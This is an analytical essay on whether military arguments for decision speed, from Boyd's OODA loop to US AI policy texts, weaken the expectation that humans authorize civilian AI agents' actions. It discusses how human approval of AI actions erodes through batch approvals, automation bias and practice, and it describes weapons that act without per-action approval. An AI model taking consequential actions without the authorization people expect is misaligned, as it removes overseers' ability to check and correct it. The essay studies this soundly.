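# Military arguments for speed in national AI policy and human authorization of civilian AI agents

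## What decision advantage, machine speed and human authorization mean

Decision advantage is a military term for the benefit of understanding a situation and acting on it sooner or better than an opponent. Commanders wanted it long before computers existed, but artificial intelligence has made it more important because software can sort sensor data and propose a response much faster than a human staff can. References to speed now also appear in American national AI policy, including President Biden's national security memorandum on AI of October 2024 and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

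Companies and public offices have begun handing work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. A cautious user expects to approve an agent's more serious actions before the agent takes them. That expectation could change if people apply military arguments for speed to civilian agents. But an officer who warns that waiting for approval loses battles is not talking about software that books travel or processes benefit claims, and most civilian tasks involve no enemy.

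### Boyd's loop

The military case for speed usually goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who retired in 1975 and then spent years briefing officers and politicians on why armies win and lose. Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. Observing means taking in information about the surroundings and the opponent. Orienting means interpreting that information in light of upbringing, culture, past experience and whatever is new in the situation. Deciding means choosing a course of action, which Boyd treated as a hypothesis, and acting tests it. The cycle then starts again with observing the result.

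A hypothetical duel shows how this favors the faster side. Pilot A completes a cycle in four seconds and pilot B in six, so after twelve seconds A has moved three times and B twice. Both of B's moves respond to a situation that A has already changed, while two of A's three moves still fit the situation when A makes them. B may be the better shot but is still acting on outdated information.

Boyd (2018), in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the posthumous edition of his briefing slides, argued that a side with a faster tempo looks ambiguous to its adversary, who can no longer form a mental picture that matches events and so overreacts to some things and underreacts to others. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* explains that "turning inside" an opponent's loop forces that opponent to start observing and orienting all over again. The same article identifies the loop as the idea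 behind Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's scheme for linking sensors and forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

Boyd's examples of the faster side winning included American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s over Korea and the German blitzkrieg of 1940. These examples illustrate the claim but don't test it. The political scientist James Johnson surveys critics who argue that Boyd's OODA loop is hard to falsify, has little empirical support and is of little use outside air combat. The claim that the faster side wins is probably best read as a rule of thumb from dogfighting that officers later extended to much larger organizations.

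### Deciding fast and buying fast

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) defines decision advantage as a competitive condition with five outcomes: awareness of the battlespace, adaptive planning, fast and resilient "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), resilient supply, and efficient business operations. Only the third mentions speed by name. *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, a chapter by Watson, a scholar at a US defense research center in Hawaii, defines the term more narrowly as the ability to generate coherent action faster than an adversary can adapt. "Decision superiority" and "decision dominance" are stronger variants of the term.

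Machine speed means that a computer system acts faster than a person could review each step, so no fixed number of seconds defines it. A program that rewrites ten thousand files in an hour is working at machine speed if nobody could read the changes in that hour. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, AI can shrink the observing and orienting steps of Boyd's loop to almost nothing, but the whole cycle runs at "augmented human speed" as long as a person holds the "decide" step.

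"Speed" means two different things in this debate. Decision speed is how fast a system or organization moves from information to action in a single case. In Watson's example, a targeting cycle shrinks from hours to minutes. Adoption speed is how fast an institution buys, approves and deploys AI. The main instruction in President Trump's June 2026 order to the military and national security agencies concerned adoption speed, directing them to take up AI more quickly (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

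Fast adoption does not imply fast decisions, or vice versa. An agency can install a new AI tool within a week and still have a clerk approve everything it produces. A navy can spend fifteen years procuring a defensive gun that then fires on its own within seconds. Decision speed matters more for human authorization because a person's approval takes time in every case, whereas faster adoption mainly shortens procurement and testing.

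Official texts make decision speed and adoption speed easy to confuse. The 2023 strategy, subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage", promises leaders "better decisions faster", which is decision speed. A few pages later, it calls for deployment in hours or days instead of months or years, which is adoption speed. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DoD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), joined the two in one sentence, presenting faster adoption as the way to keep decision superiority on the battlefield. Most of the strategy is about data quality, software delivery and staff training, but a reader could easily conclude that the Pentagon had argued for removing people from decisions.

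### Authorization and the other human checks

Human authorization is a person's approval of a particular action before a system takes it. Human oversight includes authorization, monitoring, the power to stop a system, and later review.

If an AI agent is about to pay a supplier $40,000, a requirement for human authorization holds the money until a manager approves the payment. A manager who only monitors the agent sees the payment go out. One who can also stop the agent may prevent the next payment, though perhaps not this one. An auditor who reviews the books a month later may or may not recover the money. Authorization is the only one of these checks that prevents the payment when the person does nothing, whether because they are busy, asleep or have not understood.

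Military writers express much the same difference with two phrases. A person "in the loop" must approve before the system acts, while a person "on the loop" can step in while supervising a system that acts by itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, uses related categories, which sort weapons chiefly by the operator's role in selecting targets, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets but lets the operator intervene. People routinely conflate these terms, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026).

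The directive does not generally require approval of each action, either. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted for its own draft bill in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. That is a human decision, but it is not authorization in the sense used here, because the commander does not know which particular targets the weapon will engage.

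An arrangement can also shift from one category to another without anyone changing the rules. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, describe the process in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, named after a television comedy scene in which two workers cannot keep up with a conveyor belt. Officers who receive more AI recommendations than they can handle will start approving them in bundles. The officer then knows less about each item, and the machine has in effect made the smaller choices. People may still say that a human is in the loop when the human is now on the loop. The same could happen to an office manager who approves an agent's sixty-step plan with one click.

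### When a pause loses, and what speed leaves out

The argument for speed is strongest in missile defense. Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 30 kilometers away, flying at one kilometer per second. The ship has 30 seconds. If the defensive system needs 8 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 12 to fly out, an officer has 10 seconds to read the screen, understand it and approve the shot. If five missiles arrive together and the officer reviews them one at a time, each gets two seconds. Hill and Gerras add that delays compound, because every later decision relies on older information. Requiring approval for each shot can mean losing the ship, and an officer who approves in two seconds has hardly checked anything.

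The Cipher Brief article extends the reasoning to any contest where only one side has removed the human step. Its author limits the claim to a specific class of decisions and wants rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects. The author argues that a review that has become rubber-stamping is the worst option because it delays decisions without making them safer.

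The missile case is persuasive largely because it is narrow. An object is inbound, few responses are useful, and doing nothing would be disastrous unless the object is an airliner. Watson describes a crisis in the western Pacific where these conditions gradually stop applying. An AI-enabled system detects unusual fleet movements and warns that the other side may be preparing to deploy missiles. Defensive algorithms reposition missile defenses and generate options for a preemptive strike. Within minutes, political leaders have a brief with confidence scores and recommended responses, though the attribution is still only probable. Moving the defenses within seconds looks sensible, but striking first that quickly could start a war over a misreading. Watson therefore sets a more demanding standard than speed alone, giving the advantage to whoever can "decide faster without losing control".

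In his slides, Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes what people notice, what they decide and how they act. A side that orients badly therefore makes its mistakes sooner if it cycles quickly, which is the main objection to treating the loop as a race. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, points out that Boyd never drew the familiar diagram of four circling arrows and that it grossly oversimplifies the idea.

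In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that machine learning finds patterns in past data, so its predictions get worse where data is sparse or an enemy has tampered with it. No one has a body of data on nuclear wars, so a system for nuclear crises would have to learn from simulations. People, by contrast, can reason to the best explanation of something they have never seen before. Johnson also argues that restricting automation to small tactical choices does not make it safe, because tactical choices have strategic effects. On this view, more AI makes human involvement more important at every level of command. Johnson adds that pressure and stress encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

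Part of Johnson's argument is dated. Johnson was writing about systems that did well at games and routine tasks. Four years later, the Cipher Brief author judges that AI can run the whole chain from detection to action, and that it outperforms people in some narrow tasks. Data on nuclear crises is still scarce, and the point about small decisions with large consequences still holds.

Boyd only partly supports the case for requiring human approval. His slides criticize top-down command and control as rigid and praise subordinates who act without waiting for orders. Someone who favors autonomous machines could cite that as a precedent for delegation. But Boyd's delegation rested on trust between people who had faced the same situations together and come to see them alike. The two readings of Boyd differ on whether anything comparable can exist between a commander and a machine, or between a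 manager and a software agent.

### Two claims about civilian life

The erosion claim is that military arguments for speed weaken the expectation that humans will authorize what civilian AI agents do. The confinement claim is that these arguments stay within defense and leave civilian expectations unchanged.

| Evidence | If the erosion claim is right | If the confinement claim is right |
|---|---|---|
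| Policy texts | Civilian AI policy gives military-style reasons for reducing human approval | Arguments against approval stay in defense texts, and civilian texts at most urge faster adoption |
| Law | Lawmakers loosen approval duties for civilian AI and cite rivals or tempo | Civilian duties hold or grow while defense rules change |
| Contracts | Terms from defense deals reappear in civilian ones and weaken suppliers' limits on unapproved action | Such terms stay in defense deals |
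| Practice | Users approve fewer agent actions where the military argument has reached them, even in tasks with no urgency | Approval follows cost, risk and convenience, whatever armies do |
| Opinion | People who hear the military argument grow readier to let civilian agents act unapproved | People accept speed in defense and still want approval elsewhere |

The row on practice is the easiest to misread. Approving things is tedious, so a software company has good reason to show its customers fewer prompts, even if no one there has heard the military argument for speed. A fall in approvals therefore fits both the erosion claim and commercial convenience. Much stronger evidence of erosion would be a regulator relaxing a civilian rule and giving military competition as the reason, or an experiment in which hearing the military argument changed people's answers. The confinement claim is also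 hard to test because it asserts that something did not happen, and a search that finds nothing may have been a poor search. The two claims can both be partly right, for example if erosion occurs in network security but not in hospitals.

### Why similar wording is weak evidence

Similar phrasing alone doesn't show that business arguments for speed come from military ones. In *From data to decisions*, an article for business readers, Jain (2025) praises companies whose teams can act "in hours, not days", which resembles the Pentagon's wish to deploy software in hours or days. The market research firm IDC urges executives to improve their "decision velocity". Neither passage appeals to a military example, and both serve an obvious commercial purpose.

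The resemblance may come from shared origins. Boyd held degrees in economics and industrial engineering and had studied Toyota's production system in depth by 1992, according to *The OODA Loop and Lean*, an article on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's ideas. Business schools in turn teach the OODA loop. Sometimes the military has plainly borrowed from commerce. The passage of the 2023 strategy that calls for deployment in hours or days also recommends "Agile" development and "minimum viable products", both terms from the commercial software industry, so their use in a civilian policy would not be evidence of Pentagon influence.

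A convincing case that military arguments influenced civilian policy requires more than similar wording. The military text has to come first, and there should be some trace of a connection, such as a citation, an official who worked on both documents or a copied clause. The borrowed idea also has to concern whether a person must approve an AI agent's actions. If a civilian agency copies a Pentagon sentence about rapid adoption but still requires a person to approve each payment, the copied sentence has not changed human authorization.

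## Theories of how a military argument could change civilian expectations

A military argument can change civilian expectations only if someone repeats it, copies a practice that grew out of it, or writes it into a rule. Four theories describe how that could happen: securitization, norm change through practice, race rhetoric, and the lowering of risk thresholds. Most of the work on these theories is about weapons or national strategy, and the step into civilian life is usually its least developed part.

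A hypothetical example helps to compare how, under each theory, a military argument for speed could affect a company's decision about whether to let an AI agent make payments without a manager's approval. The company receives 400 invoices a month. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and prepares the payment. At present, a finance manager approves each payment before any money leaves the account.

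### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They wanted to explain how an ordinary political question turns into a question of survival. Their answer was that somebody has to present it that way, and others have to agree. The argument has three premises:

1. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the existence of something valued, such as the nation.
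2. An audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the declaration.
3. That acceptance lets the government take exceptional measures and break rules that would otherwise bind it.

In the invoice case, a president might declare that the country will lose its independence if a rival automates its economy first. Legislators who accept this claim might suspend a law that requires a person to approve automated payments. The company would then drop its approval step because the law no longer required it. If approval is only the company's own habit, the government has no rule to suspend, and securitization explains very little.

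The best objection to securitization theory is that democracies often respond to declared threats with ordinary laws. *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (Floyd, 2016) lists research that found this for migration, climate change, HIV/AIDS and European border security. Buzan and colleagues never quite settled whether such cases count as securitization. In one passage they treat emergency action and rule-breaking as components of it, while in another they require only that someone argue that a threat is existential. Stritzel (2007) also criticized internal tensions in the theory, which rests on the speech, the speaker, the audience and a set of favorable conditions. The ambiguity matters for AI policy because if a tax credit for companies that buy AI counts as an exceptional measure, nearly every law that mentions a foreign rival is an act of securitization, but if it doesn't, the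 theory misses most of what governments do.

Floyd's revision is easier to test. Floyd considers securitization successful when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or a subordinate then changes what they do, and the person who raised the threat uses it to justify the change. Floyd drops the requirements that an audience consent and that the threat be existential, arguing that scholars had simply stipulated them. A payments regulator would meet Floyd's criteria by warning of a foreign rival, scrapping the approval rule and citing the rival as the reason. Evidence that the regulator scrapped the rule to save companies money would count against securitization as the explanation, as would a minister warning about the rival for years while the rule stayed in force. However, the test relies on officials' stated reasons, and a regulator under pressure from software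 companies might well cite national security instead.

### Norm change through practice

Norms can also change without anyone declaring anything. Research on international norms has mostly looked at public debate, such as treaty negotiations. As Bode and Huelss (2018) argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, norms also form while people design, test and use weapons. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works in an organization, such as efficiency or obedience to orders. Their argument can be put in four steps:

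1. Designers and operators adopt a procedure because it is efficient.
2. They repeat it until it is the normal way of working.
3. A broad principle such as "human control" has no agreed content, so the procedure comes to define what the principle requires.
4. People start to regard the procedure as right, where before they regarded it as useful.

Air defense is the oldest example. Designers began adding autonomous functions to it in the 1960s because existing systems could not react quickly enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles, according to *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025). The French Crotale system automates all the decisions in detecting and tracking a target, and its operator has limited time to override its choice of sensor. Operators who must authorize a shot often have only a couple of seconds to decide. Bode links the difficulty of supervising such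 systems to the downing of three civilian airliners and to two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The idea of control is even looser for newer weapons. Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area before diving onto a target. Some that Bode examined can stay in the air for six hours, and the precise target is still unclear at launch. Most manufacturers nevertheless describe them as having a human in or on the loop.

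Bode describes the current norm, that a couple of seconds of human involvement is enough, as the unintentional result of small design choices that many states made over decades. Diplomats could have questioned this norm at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. But Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, found that participants ignored the reduced human role, distanced themselves from it or approved of it, without scrutinizing it.

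*How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) reports Bode's worry about a "slippery slope" from war to everyday life. If people accept less human control where the stakes are highest, similar reductions may come to seem normal in policing, welfare and employment. Bode raised this concern in an interview, and the research on air defense and loitering munitions does not test it.

The theory fits the invoice case, but tedium and a good track record are enough to explain that case without any military influence. For three months the finance manager approves every payment and finds no errors. The manager then starts approving invoices in batches of 50, and later reads only a weekly summary. By that point human authorization has disappeared, although the company's written policy still requires it. The company's auditor accepts the weekly summary because other companies also rely on one.

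The best objection to using the theory to support the erosion claim is that it explains how approval can weaken in any workplace, with or without military ties. Bode also places much of the military practice out of public view, and accountants can hardly copy a norm they have never seen. Shared products are a more likely route for military influence, since military and civilian systems use largely the same underlying technologies, according to Ruigrok. The norm faces resistance even within the armed forces. Bode and Huelss note that militaries are built around control, and that the US military has canceled several autonomous weapons programs after spending heavily on them.

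Comparing companies could separate the two causes. If military practice matters, companies that work closely with defense should stop requiring human approval for agents' payments sooner than similar companies without those ties. If both groups drop the requirement at the same rate, the theory of practice could still be right about how norms change, but the military would have had little influence on this change.

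### Race rhetoric

Race rhetoric can influence an individual manager in a meeting, whereas securitization and practice concern what governments and organizations do. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the narrative that countries are racing to develop AI from an actual race, and warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance. They observed that people were using the language of a race both in military contexts and more widely.

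The warning is based on the idea that, in a race, time spent on checks helps the rival, so a person who asks for more checks appears willing to lose. Under that pressure, people stop asking or their colleagues overrule them. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, similarly argued that the perception of a race would push every country to deploy unsafe AI. Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, warned that a state in a hurry might sidestep ethical principles altogether.

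Suppose the company's finance director hears a minister say that the country must not lose the AI race. The finance manager then asks to keep approving payments over $10,000. The director would have thought this prudent a week earlier, but now sees it as foot-dragging and overrules the manager. This can happen without a new law or a government emergency measure, so race rhetoric could affect companies that securitization would not.

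The main weakness of this theory is that talk of a race is mostly about adopting AI quickly, which does not require a company to drop human approval. The rhetoric could even favor safeguards. Chatham House considers the possibility that governments will treat ethical principles as a way to get ahead. A government that expected trustworthy AI to sell better might require human approval to help it win the race. Chatham House regards this as a risk because ethics would become a means rather than an end, but the approval step would survive, at least as long as it seemed to help.

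The effects of the rhetoric are also hard to separate from those of real competition. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric reflects actual changes, such as industry labs competing for a small pool of researchers. If a competitor cuts its costs by dropping approvals, a company's finance director has a reason to do the same, even without hearing any argument about China.

All three publications warn about what could happen, but none measures an effect on human approval of civilian AI agents' actions. Experiments can test the mechanism directly by describing AI development as a race to some people and in neutral terms to others. If both groups wanted the same amount of human approval, that would count against the theory. So would a period in which politicians talked increasingly about a race while companies' approval rules stayed the same.

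### Lower risk thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute define risk tolerance as the amount of risk that a society or individual will withstand. A risk threshold is the level of exposure above which someone must act to reduce the risk. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people per year, roughly the risk that people already accept in everyday life. Engineers can check whether a plant stays below that limit.

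Their argument runs as follows:

1. Democratic institutions traditionally set the thresholds for dangerous technologies, and technical experts estimated the risks.
2. No such institution has set thresholds for AI, so AI companies and AI safety organizations have stepped in with standards of their own.
3. These groups use an arms race with China to justify adopting military AI quickly, under weaker standards than other safety-critical systems must meet.
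4. Military standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so low thresholds in defense may spread to areas such as policing, energy and border control.

If companies came to tolerate more errors, they could stop requiring human approval even if nobody argued against it. Suppose the payment agent gets one invoice in 100 wrong and the finance manager catches nine out of ten errors. The company handles 4,800 invoices a year, so it makes about five wrong payments with the manager's approval and 48 without. If it tolerates one wrong payment in 1,000, it needs the manager. Now suppose that defense agencies start buying agents with an error rate of one in 100, and that rate becomes an accepted standard for business software. The agent meets that standard without the manager, so the manager's review looks like an unnecessary expense.

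The strongest objection to Khlaaf and Myers West's theory is that an arms race is not enough to lower civilian standards, and their own evidence supports it. Starr, who had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb on the Manhattan Project, formalized risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and the resulting thresholds still guide safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West say the difference is that elected representatives and regulators deliberated over nuclear risk, whereas technologists are setting the terms for AI. That may be right, but it makes the military argument only part of the explanation, because a country could hand risk decisions to companies for purely commercial reasons.

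The evidence connecting military and civilian standards is also weak. Khlaaf and Myers West say that precedents run in both directions, but they cite a 2018 presentation called "NATO use of civil standards", whose title suggests that the military was adopting civilian standards. They write only that low thresholds "may" spread to civilian infrastructure. They are also concerned with safety-critical systems, whereas a mistaken payment rarely causes a death.

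Their prediction would look wrong if defense agencies accepted less reliable AI for several years while civilian standards bodies kept their limits. A civilian standard that adopted a military error rate and cited the military source would be strong evidence for the prediction.

### Influence from industry to the military

Some influence clearly runs from civilian life to defense. Elke Schwarz, a scholar at Queen Mary University of London, describes an "inverted hierarchy" in which technology companies and their investors now set the pace of military innovation instead of the government. Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, traces this to how venture capital makes money. About 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, so investors need a few companies to grow enormously within roughly ten years. They encourage "blitzscaling", or putting speed ahead of efficiency even when the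 outcome is uncertain. Military buyers are slow and cautious, and investors have lobbied to change that.

Venture investment in American military startups more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Officials have also adopted the language of startups. Schwarz quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, as saying at a venture capital event that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars". She made an exception for the law and the Constitution.

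If Schwarz is right, a software company might remove the approval step from its payment agent because customers find it tedious and the company needs to keep them happy to grow fast. It might later sell the same agent to a military supply office, describing it as a source of decision advantage. Someone who compared the company's civilian and military sales brochures could wrongly conclude that a military idea had spread to business.

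The history of air defense counts against a strong version of this view. The American Phalanx gun, which can track and engage targets automatically, entered service in the late 1970s. In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) dates venture capital's return to defense to the mid-2010s. Navies had therefore let machines make firing decisions decades earlier, because missiles were fast. Schwarz also points out that Silicon Valley grew up on military money, and that a missile manufacturer was its largest employer until the 1990s. The paper opens with the philosopher Simone Weil's 1933 remark that modern war inextricably mixes the military and the economic. It may be impossible to say whether the military or the technology industry first developed a general enthusiasm for speed.

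Caution about civilian AI might also spread to the military. China regulates civilian AI quite heavily, and Bode told Ruigrok that it would be interesting to know whether this affects Chinese military systems. A developer who sells the army a product built to comply with civilian rules has already accepted some limits.

### The case for confinement

The first argument that military reasoning will stay confined to military policy is that civilian work falls under different laws. International humanitarian law and defense directives govern weapons, while commercial and payments law governs invoices. A defense ministry can therefore rewrite its rules on autonomous weapons without changing a company's duties in handling invoices.

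The arguments also have different audiences. Officers and defense committees hear the case for firing within seconds, and accepting it doesn't commit them to any view about accounting software. Early opinion research that Bode and Huelss cite suggests that support for autonomous weapons may depend on whether the weapons protect a country's own troops or respond to a foreign power that is developing them, but neither reason applies to paying a supplier.

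Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop rewards speed because an opponent is going through the same cycle. Most civilian tasks have no opponent. An invoice is often due in 30 days, so no harm is done if the finance manager approves it after lunch. Invoice fraud does involve an opponent, but a pause helps the defender, whereas in missile defense it helps the attacker. A fraudster who sends a forged invoice hopes the company will pay before anyone phones the real supplier, because money is hard to recover once paid.

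Finally, liability gives companies a reason to be careful. A company that pays a forged invoice usually loses the money, and its auditor will want to know who approved the payment. Responsibility for an autonomous weapon's mistake, by contrast, may be unclear because programmers, commanders and politicians all had a part in it.

These barriers do not always hold. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the manager, or its supplier agrees to cover losses, liability favors letting it pay without the manager's approval. The military argument fits network security much better than accounting, because network security has real opponents who act at machine speed. Military and civilian products are also less separate than the laws that govern them. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize militaries for using models that are not separate from the commercial versions. A setting that lets an agent act without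 asking could reach the company in a software update, even if nobody there had heard of decision advantage.

A strict version of the confinement claim would be false if even one civilian authority dropped an approval requirement and cited military competition as a reason. The claim that such cases are rare is more plausible, but testing it requires counting the approval rules that civilian authorities have loosened and recording the reasons they gave.

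## Speed in US policy texts from military doctrine to the 2025 AI Action Plan

US military officers had terms for fast decision-making long before the White House had an AI strategy. The main documents are dated and mostly public, so a reader can check whether those terms later appeared in national policy. Searching for the terms is not enough, because an official can argue for speed without using them or use them to argue for something else.

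### From decision superiority to decision advantage

*Joint Vision 2020* (2000) was a plan by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for what the US armed forces should be able to do twenty years later. It defined "decision superiority" as "better decisions arrived at and implemented faster than an opponent can react". According to the plan, a force first gains information superiority, which means gathering and distributing information while stopping the enemy from doing so. Commanders and their staffs turn that information into knowledge and then into decisions. Good, early decisions help the force achieve "full spectrum dominance", the ability to defeat any adversary and control any situation.

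The planners wrote that better information does not automatically produce better decisions, because officers also need experience, training and suitable organizations. They added that information systems bring "friction and fog" of their own.

The definition of decision superiority also covers operations without an enemy, such as humanitarian relief and support to domestic authorities. In these operations, it means working fast enough to influence events and complete the mission. Without an opponent to outpace, the force usually has time to get someone's approval, so the definition does not clearly extend the military argument for speed to civilian life.

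*Joint Vision 2020* also uses the phrase "human in the loop," but its discussion treats this as a subject for study and does not require a person to approve what a machine does. It says that some in the military were paying too much attention to information and too little to the people who make decisions. It notes that machines, unlike people, can operate continuously. It also warns that giving everyone the same detailed information could tempt senior officers to control too much, or leave junior officers making choices with strategic consequences.

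The *Final Report* (2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence moved AI to the center of the discussion. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) described the congressionally established commission's two years of work on how to bring AI rapidly into military operations, which is a matter of adoption speed. The commission also predicted that warfare "will pit algorithm against algorithm", a line The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race with China* used as its subheading. This prediction is implicitly a claim about decision speed, because nobody has time to review each exchange if one program is answering another's moves.

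The commission wrote of a "race for AI supremacy" but denied that it resembled the race to the moon. It called AI "a field of fields", borrowing Thomas Edison's description of electricity, rather than a single breakthrough. A country that skips some human checks to reach the moon first can restore them after the landing. But competition across a whole field of technologies has no obvious finish, so officials may never restore a check they drop "until we win".

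By 2023 the Department of Defense preferred the term "decision advantage", and its data and AI strategy of that year mixed the speed of making decisions with the speed of adopting technology. The phrase "the speed of relevance" appears twice in the strategy, both times about how quickly the department adopts new technology. In the conclusion, the department wrote that "we cannot afford to wait", again about adoption.

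The 2023 strategy also extended the idea to far more people, with the department arguing that advantage in war depends on hundreds or thousands of decisions by staff far from the front. This makes the military argument more relevant to civilian life, because a Pentagon clerk who pays suppliers does much the same job as a clerk in a company. But the strategy offers such staff better data and analysis and does not tell anyone to stop requiring their approval. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks likewise left the decisions to commanders when she presented the strategy, telling reporters that AI could "accelerate the speed of commanders' decisions" and make them more accurate, according to the Department of Defense.

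Little documentary evidence links the strategy back to 2000. The oldest guidance it lists as a basis dates from 2018. "Decision superiority" and "decision advantage" are connected mostly because the same institution kept using similar words for a similar idea.

### "Responsible speed" in the 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October 2024. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), national security adviser Jake Sullivan presented it to students at the National Defense University as the country's first strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" in national security. President Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11 in June 2026.

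AGORA, a research archive of AI policy documents, holds the full public text of the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The text does not contain the terms "decision advantage", "decision superiority" or "machine speed". It uses the word "speed" three times, and none of these uses concerns how quickly a system decides. The first refers to how fast the technology is developing. The second is in an instruction to find ways to increase "the speed of acquisitions, validation, and delivery" of AI. The third is in the phrase "responsible speed", which describes how the government should put AI to use.

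The reasoning behind "responsible speed" starts from competition. In the memorandum, the White House argued that:

1. Rivals had made AI a top priority and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government support.
2. Most of the recent progress had happened in private companies, so the government had to change its own organization to make use of it.
3. A government that moved too slowly would lose ground to those rivals.
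4. Losing ground would harm national security and also "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide".

The fourth step is the most open to objection. If falling behind endangers human rights everywhere, an official could present almost any delay as a danger to human rights, including one meant to protect them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that race language could affect safeguards in this way. Biden's staff partly guarded against this risk by including the safety and trustworthiness of American AI in what the government had to secure quickly.

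Some of the deadlines apply to safety work. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far AI models could assist offensive cyber operations, according to the text in AGORA. The Department of Energy had to complete a first nuclear-risk evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. These deadlines put time pressure on the evaluators, so not every use of "rapid" is an argument against human control.

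The word "approval" can be misread in the same way. Agencies were to "accelerate responsible approval of AI systems" for national security networks, which means approving a product before anyone installs it, not approving what the product later does.

The memorandum's strongest phrase about people in military operations is "responsible human chain of command and control", which is part of a commitment to keep military use of AI accountable. For example, a colonel who sends six drones to search a valley answers for the result even if nobody approves their routes. Like the Pentagon's older phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", it describes human oversight but does not require a person to authorize each action. The AGORA text repeats the Pentagon's phrase in a list of risks, which includes automation bias and the risk that operators who do not understand a system may be unable to exercise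 such judgment.

The memorandum has a classified annex that covers sensitive matters, including countering adversaries' use of AI. An argument for reacting faster than an opponent would most naturally appear there, but nobody outside the government can check whether it does. This gap matters more for the history of military thinking than for the claim that military arguments for speed erode human authorization of civilian AI agents, since a hospital manager cannot adopt an argument from a secret document. The annex could still have an indirect effect through officials who read it and later wrote public rules.

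### What the companion framework required of people

The White House set out the actual rules in a second document issued the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework regulates prohibited uses, high-impact uses, and uses that affect federal personnel.

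Biden had instructed the drafters to keep the framework as consistent as feasible with M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget's March 2024 rules for AI in the rest of government. So the best-documented borrowing in any of these texts runs from civilian policy to national security. The civilian rules came first, the AGORA text names them as the model, and the drafters borrowed a set of safeguards from them. Showing that a military argument reached civilian policy would require the same kind of evidence.

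Many of the prohibitions protect individual rights. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights, for example, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. Other prohibitions specify what a person must do, and they vary a good deal in strength:

- AI could not make the final determination in an immigration or asylum case, so a person had to decide.
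- AI could estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if the agency had tested it rigorously and trained staff with responsibility for the estimates oversaw it.
- An agency could distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output if it gave readers sufficient warning, so no analyst had to approve the content.

The nuclear rule is the only place where the White House framework uses the phrase "in the loop". Agencies could not use AI to remove a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to analysis on which the president would rely, as well as to the launch, so the rule is broader than the Stars and Stripes summary, which described a ban on systems that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. Agencies could still use AI in nuclear command, for example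 to search radar data for missiles, as long as people remained in the loop for the critical steps.

This rule counts against the view that human approval must give way whenever time is short. A president facing an incoming nuclear attack might have only minutes, yet the White House required human involvement in that decision and left more room for automation in slower work such as intelligence reporting. It evidently gave more weight to how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone could undo it, than to the time available.

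The rule also does little to stop people from dropping out of the loop unintentionally, because its prohibitions apply to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing. Officers in a warning center could slip from examining each AI alert to accepting it at a glance, the gradual change that Hill and Gerras described, without anyone intending to remove a person from the loop.

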